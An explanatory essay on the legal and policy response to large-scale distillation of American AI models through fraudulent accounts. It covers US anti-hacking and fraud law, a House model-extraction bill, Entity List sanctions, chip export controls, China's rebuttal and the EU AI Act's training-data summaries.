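The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it illegal to use a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't broken the Act when he looked up a licence plate in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account probably doesn't break the Act by training a model on the answers.

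False accounts change this. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court in California found Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Alibaba's alleged switch to a new pool of accounts after a ban sounds like the same conduct.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the Act would help developers. According to Just Security, it may fit these campaigns better than trade-secret law because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Henderson and Lemley wrote before Anthropic had described networks of thousands of false accounts, and they were mainly asking whether a company can enforce its terms against people who ignore them.

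Fraud is also a natural charge against someone who lies about who they are. It used to be unclear whether someone who lied but paid the full price had committed fraud. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win public repair work, even though he did the work. It is still unclear whether a model's answers count as "property", which the federal wire fraud law requires. The case would be much simpler if the person had used stolen payment cards.

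In many campaigns, though, the proxy service told the lies, so a prosecutor would have to show that the Chinese developer knew about them. Just Security also notes that American indictments are hard to enforce against people in China.

### Why nobody has tested these claims

As of March 2025, Henderson and Lemley had found no model developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or an injunction in court. Public accounts of the 2026 campaigns describe bans, letters to Congress and government warnings, but no lawsuit against a distiller. The closest case is a February 2025 lawsuit over hidden instructions rather than distillation. The medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of using a false medical identity to extract the instructions from OpenEvidence's system.

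Developers have practical reasons to hesitate before suing. An American judgment is hard to collect from a company whose assets are in China. A lawsuit could also force a developer to reveal how it detects distillation campaigns and how it obtained its own training data. If the developer lost, every competitor would know that the terms of service don't bind them.

The first of these reasons doesn't apply to xAI, an American company whose owner testified that it had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. OpenAI doesn't seem to have sued xAI over this either. It may have other reasons, but Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers avoid such cases because they might well lose.

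### The charge of inconsistency

The companies that complain about distillation trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, yet their terms forbid customers to use the models' outputs to build competing ones. Lemley and Henderson see "a certain hypocrisy" in this, as quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025). Elon Musk answered Anthropic's February report by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security.

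The companies say in court that their training is fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying of copyrighted works. Their complaints against distillers are mostly about false accounts, broken terms of service and the danger of copies without safeguards. Just Security also responds that authors can sue American companies in American courts, while Chinese distillers are hard to hold to account. It also argues that the government's security interest would remain even if the companies had behaved badly.

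*Bartz v. Anthropic* supports part of this defence. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The judge treated learning from a text and obtaining it as separate questions. The companies now draw the same reasonable distinction against distillers, although Anthropic also obtained texts improperly.

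The ruling gives less support to the ban on competing models. If a developer may learn from a novelist's books without permission, it needs a good reason why a rival may not learn from its model's answers. One possible reason is that the copy competes directly with the original. In 2025 a judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used legal summaries from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed. But people wrote those summaries, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce.

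So the charge of inconsistency is strong against the non-compete clause but weak against complaints about stolen credentials. Henderson and Lemley would like legislators to decide which uses of a model are harmful, instead of companies deciding through their own terms.

### The White House memorandum

The administration's main policy document is still Michael Kratsios's memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4). Besides the accusation, it contains four commitments, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes or describes. The government will share information with American AI companies about who is distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

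None of this penalises anyone, and the memorandum doesn't name any companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In a June memorandum, the president told the Defense Secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting their models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

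Competition law limits how far the companies can cooperate. Rivals that exchange information can look like a cartel, and Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was limiting what the companies shared about distillation. A Just Security article argues that narrow sharing of security information would be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will restrict it until the government confirms this. The government gave such an assurance for cybersecurity information in 2014, and the Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked for the same for distillation.

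### The bill on model extraction

The main bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would create a route to penalties. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans from Michigan, introduced it on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

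- it gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and pattern, coordination between accounts, or how the requests correspond to the development of a rival model.

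Within 180 days, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had sold access through fraudulent accounts. It would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their American property.

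The third condition makes a company's own terms part of federal law, which is close to what Henderson and Lemley advise against. For this reason, the Center for Data Innovation thinks the bill's definition is too broad, though it supports the bill. The bill also counts any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", whatever country they live in. A German university group that trained a small model on GPT's answers could therefore end up on the list, while an American company that did the same could not.

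In other places the bill may be too narrow. Because the conditions describe "querying", a company that only buys transcripts may not be covered. The vote on the Entity List, unlike the property sanctions, covers only attacks that take place after the government finishes its assessment. The assessment may take 180 days, and the vote is due within 210, so officials might have only a month of new conduct to consider.

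These details may have changed, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it in April, by 43 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker The Lobby (2026). Huizenga also filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to attach it to a larger bill, but that doesn't seem to have made it law. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

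A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a Republican and a Democrat introduced it on 22 October. It would have NIST, the government's standards institute, agree with the industry on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them. The bill went to the House science committee.

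### Sanctions and listings

Under existing law, the government can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. This is far easier to show than a breach of contract or a theft of secrets. Just Security recommends that the government start with the Entity List and move on to financial sanctions if the distillation campaigns continue.

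An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. But in June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government had delayed the decision to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 23 November the Commerce Department listed seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex. The stated reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, not distillation. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the previous additions were in October 2025. If so, no company was added to the list for distillation between Anthropic's first accusations and 23 November.

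Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List wouldn't by itself stop the copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but by Anthropic's account, Zhipu was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what American companies may supply to Zhipu, but it doesn't prevent a proxy service from opening accounts under other names. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and the risk intelligence firm Kharon found that some Chinese companies had done so within weeks.

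Full financial sanctions would be harder to avoid, but they would also affect Americans. Many American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and according to Just Security, whether they could continue would be a difficult question. Cloud providers would have to check their customers more thoroughly, and industry groups have already complained about the burden.

### Does distillation undermine chip controls?

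The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep a lead in computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports Huizenga's bill, calls distillation a loophole in these controls because a company can copy an American model instead of training its own. Just Security makes a similar argument.

Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion in February, arguing that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a company needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy institute memo, recommends that the government address the link between distillation and access to chips.

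A rough calculation shows where each side is right. The computing needed to train a model is approximately

$$C\approx 6NT$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and $T$ is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning a model doesn't change $N$, so the cost of fine-tuning relative to pretraining depends only on the number of tokens. For Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, in billions of tokens, the ratio is

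$$\frac{20}{14{,}800}\approx 0.14\%$$

Any company that can pretrain a model like V3 can easily do this fine-tuning, so chip controls can hardly prevent it. But they can limit the earlier pretraining, the later reinforcement learning, and the number of customers the finished model can serve.

Distillation therefore lets a company do more with its chips, mainly by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point, but the company still needs the chips. How much this weakens export controls depends on how much computing power distillation saves, which nobody has measured for a leading Chinese model.

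American chip policy has been inconsistent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her report doesn't mention the distillation bill, so Congress may legislate on chips first.

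### China's position

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In a statement on 9 September, the ministry denied the US accusations of distillation and said that American security agencies were using state power to protect a few companies' commercial interests. It also objected to the companies' user agreements, which it said contain "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms." National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the statement in full.

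Henderson and Lemley also criticise terms that prevent competition, so the ministry's complaint isn't just propaganda. But an unfair clause doesn't give anyone the right to get around it with stolen credentials, and the ministry doesn't mention the false accounts.

The ministry also says that American companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models. This is partly true, since Nvidia's Nemotron models and reportedly Thinking Machines' Inkling learned from Chinese ones. These examples are good evidence that distillation is a normal technique, but not of a double standard about access, because the Chinese models are open-weight and their licences generally allow this kind of use.

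The threat of countermeasures is credible. In June, after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. The ten include two rare earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Global Times, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Just Security thinks restrictions on critical minerals would be the most harmful retaliation, since the US has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing couldn't do much direct harm to American AI companies because they do so little business in China.

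The Chinese ministry also says it is willing to discuss AI with the US on equal terms, in a dialogue that the two presidents have agreed to hold. The US could agree to hold back on sanctions in return for an end to the false accounts. Huizenga's bill would allow this, because the president could choose whether and when to impose the sanctions.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit distilling a competitor's model, but it requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where developers must name the models on the market that they used to generate training text.

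This rule could produce the information the American debate lacks. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers and offers it in Europe, the company's summary should say so. But a company that had broken another's terms would have a reason to leave this out, and the Commission would have to find out another way. A company that had bought transcripts might also list them as third-party data without naming the model that generated them.
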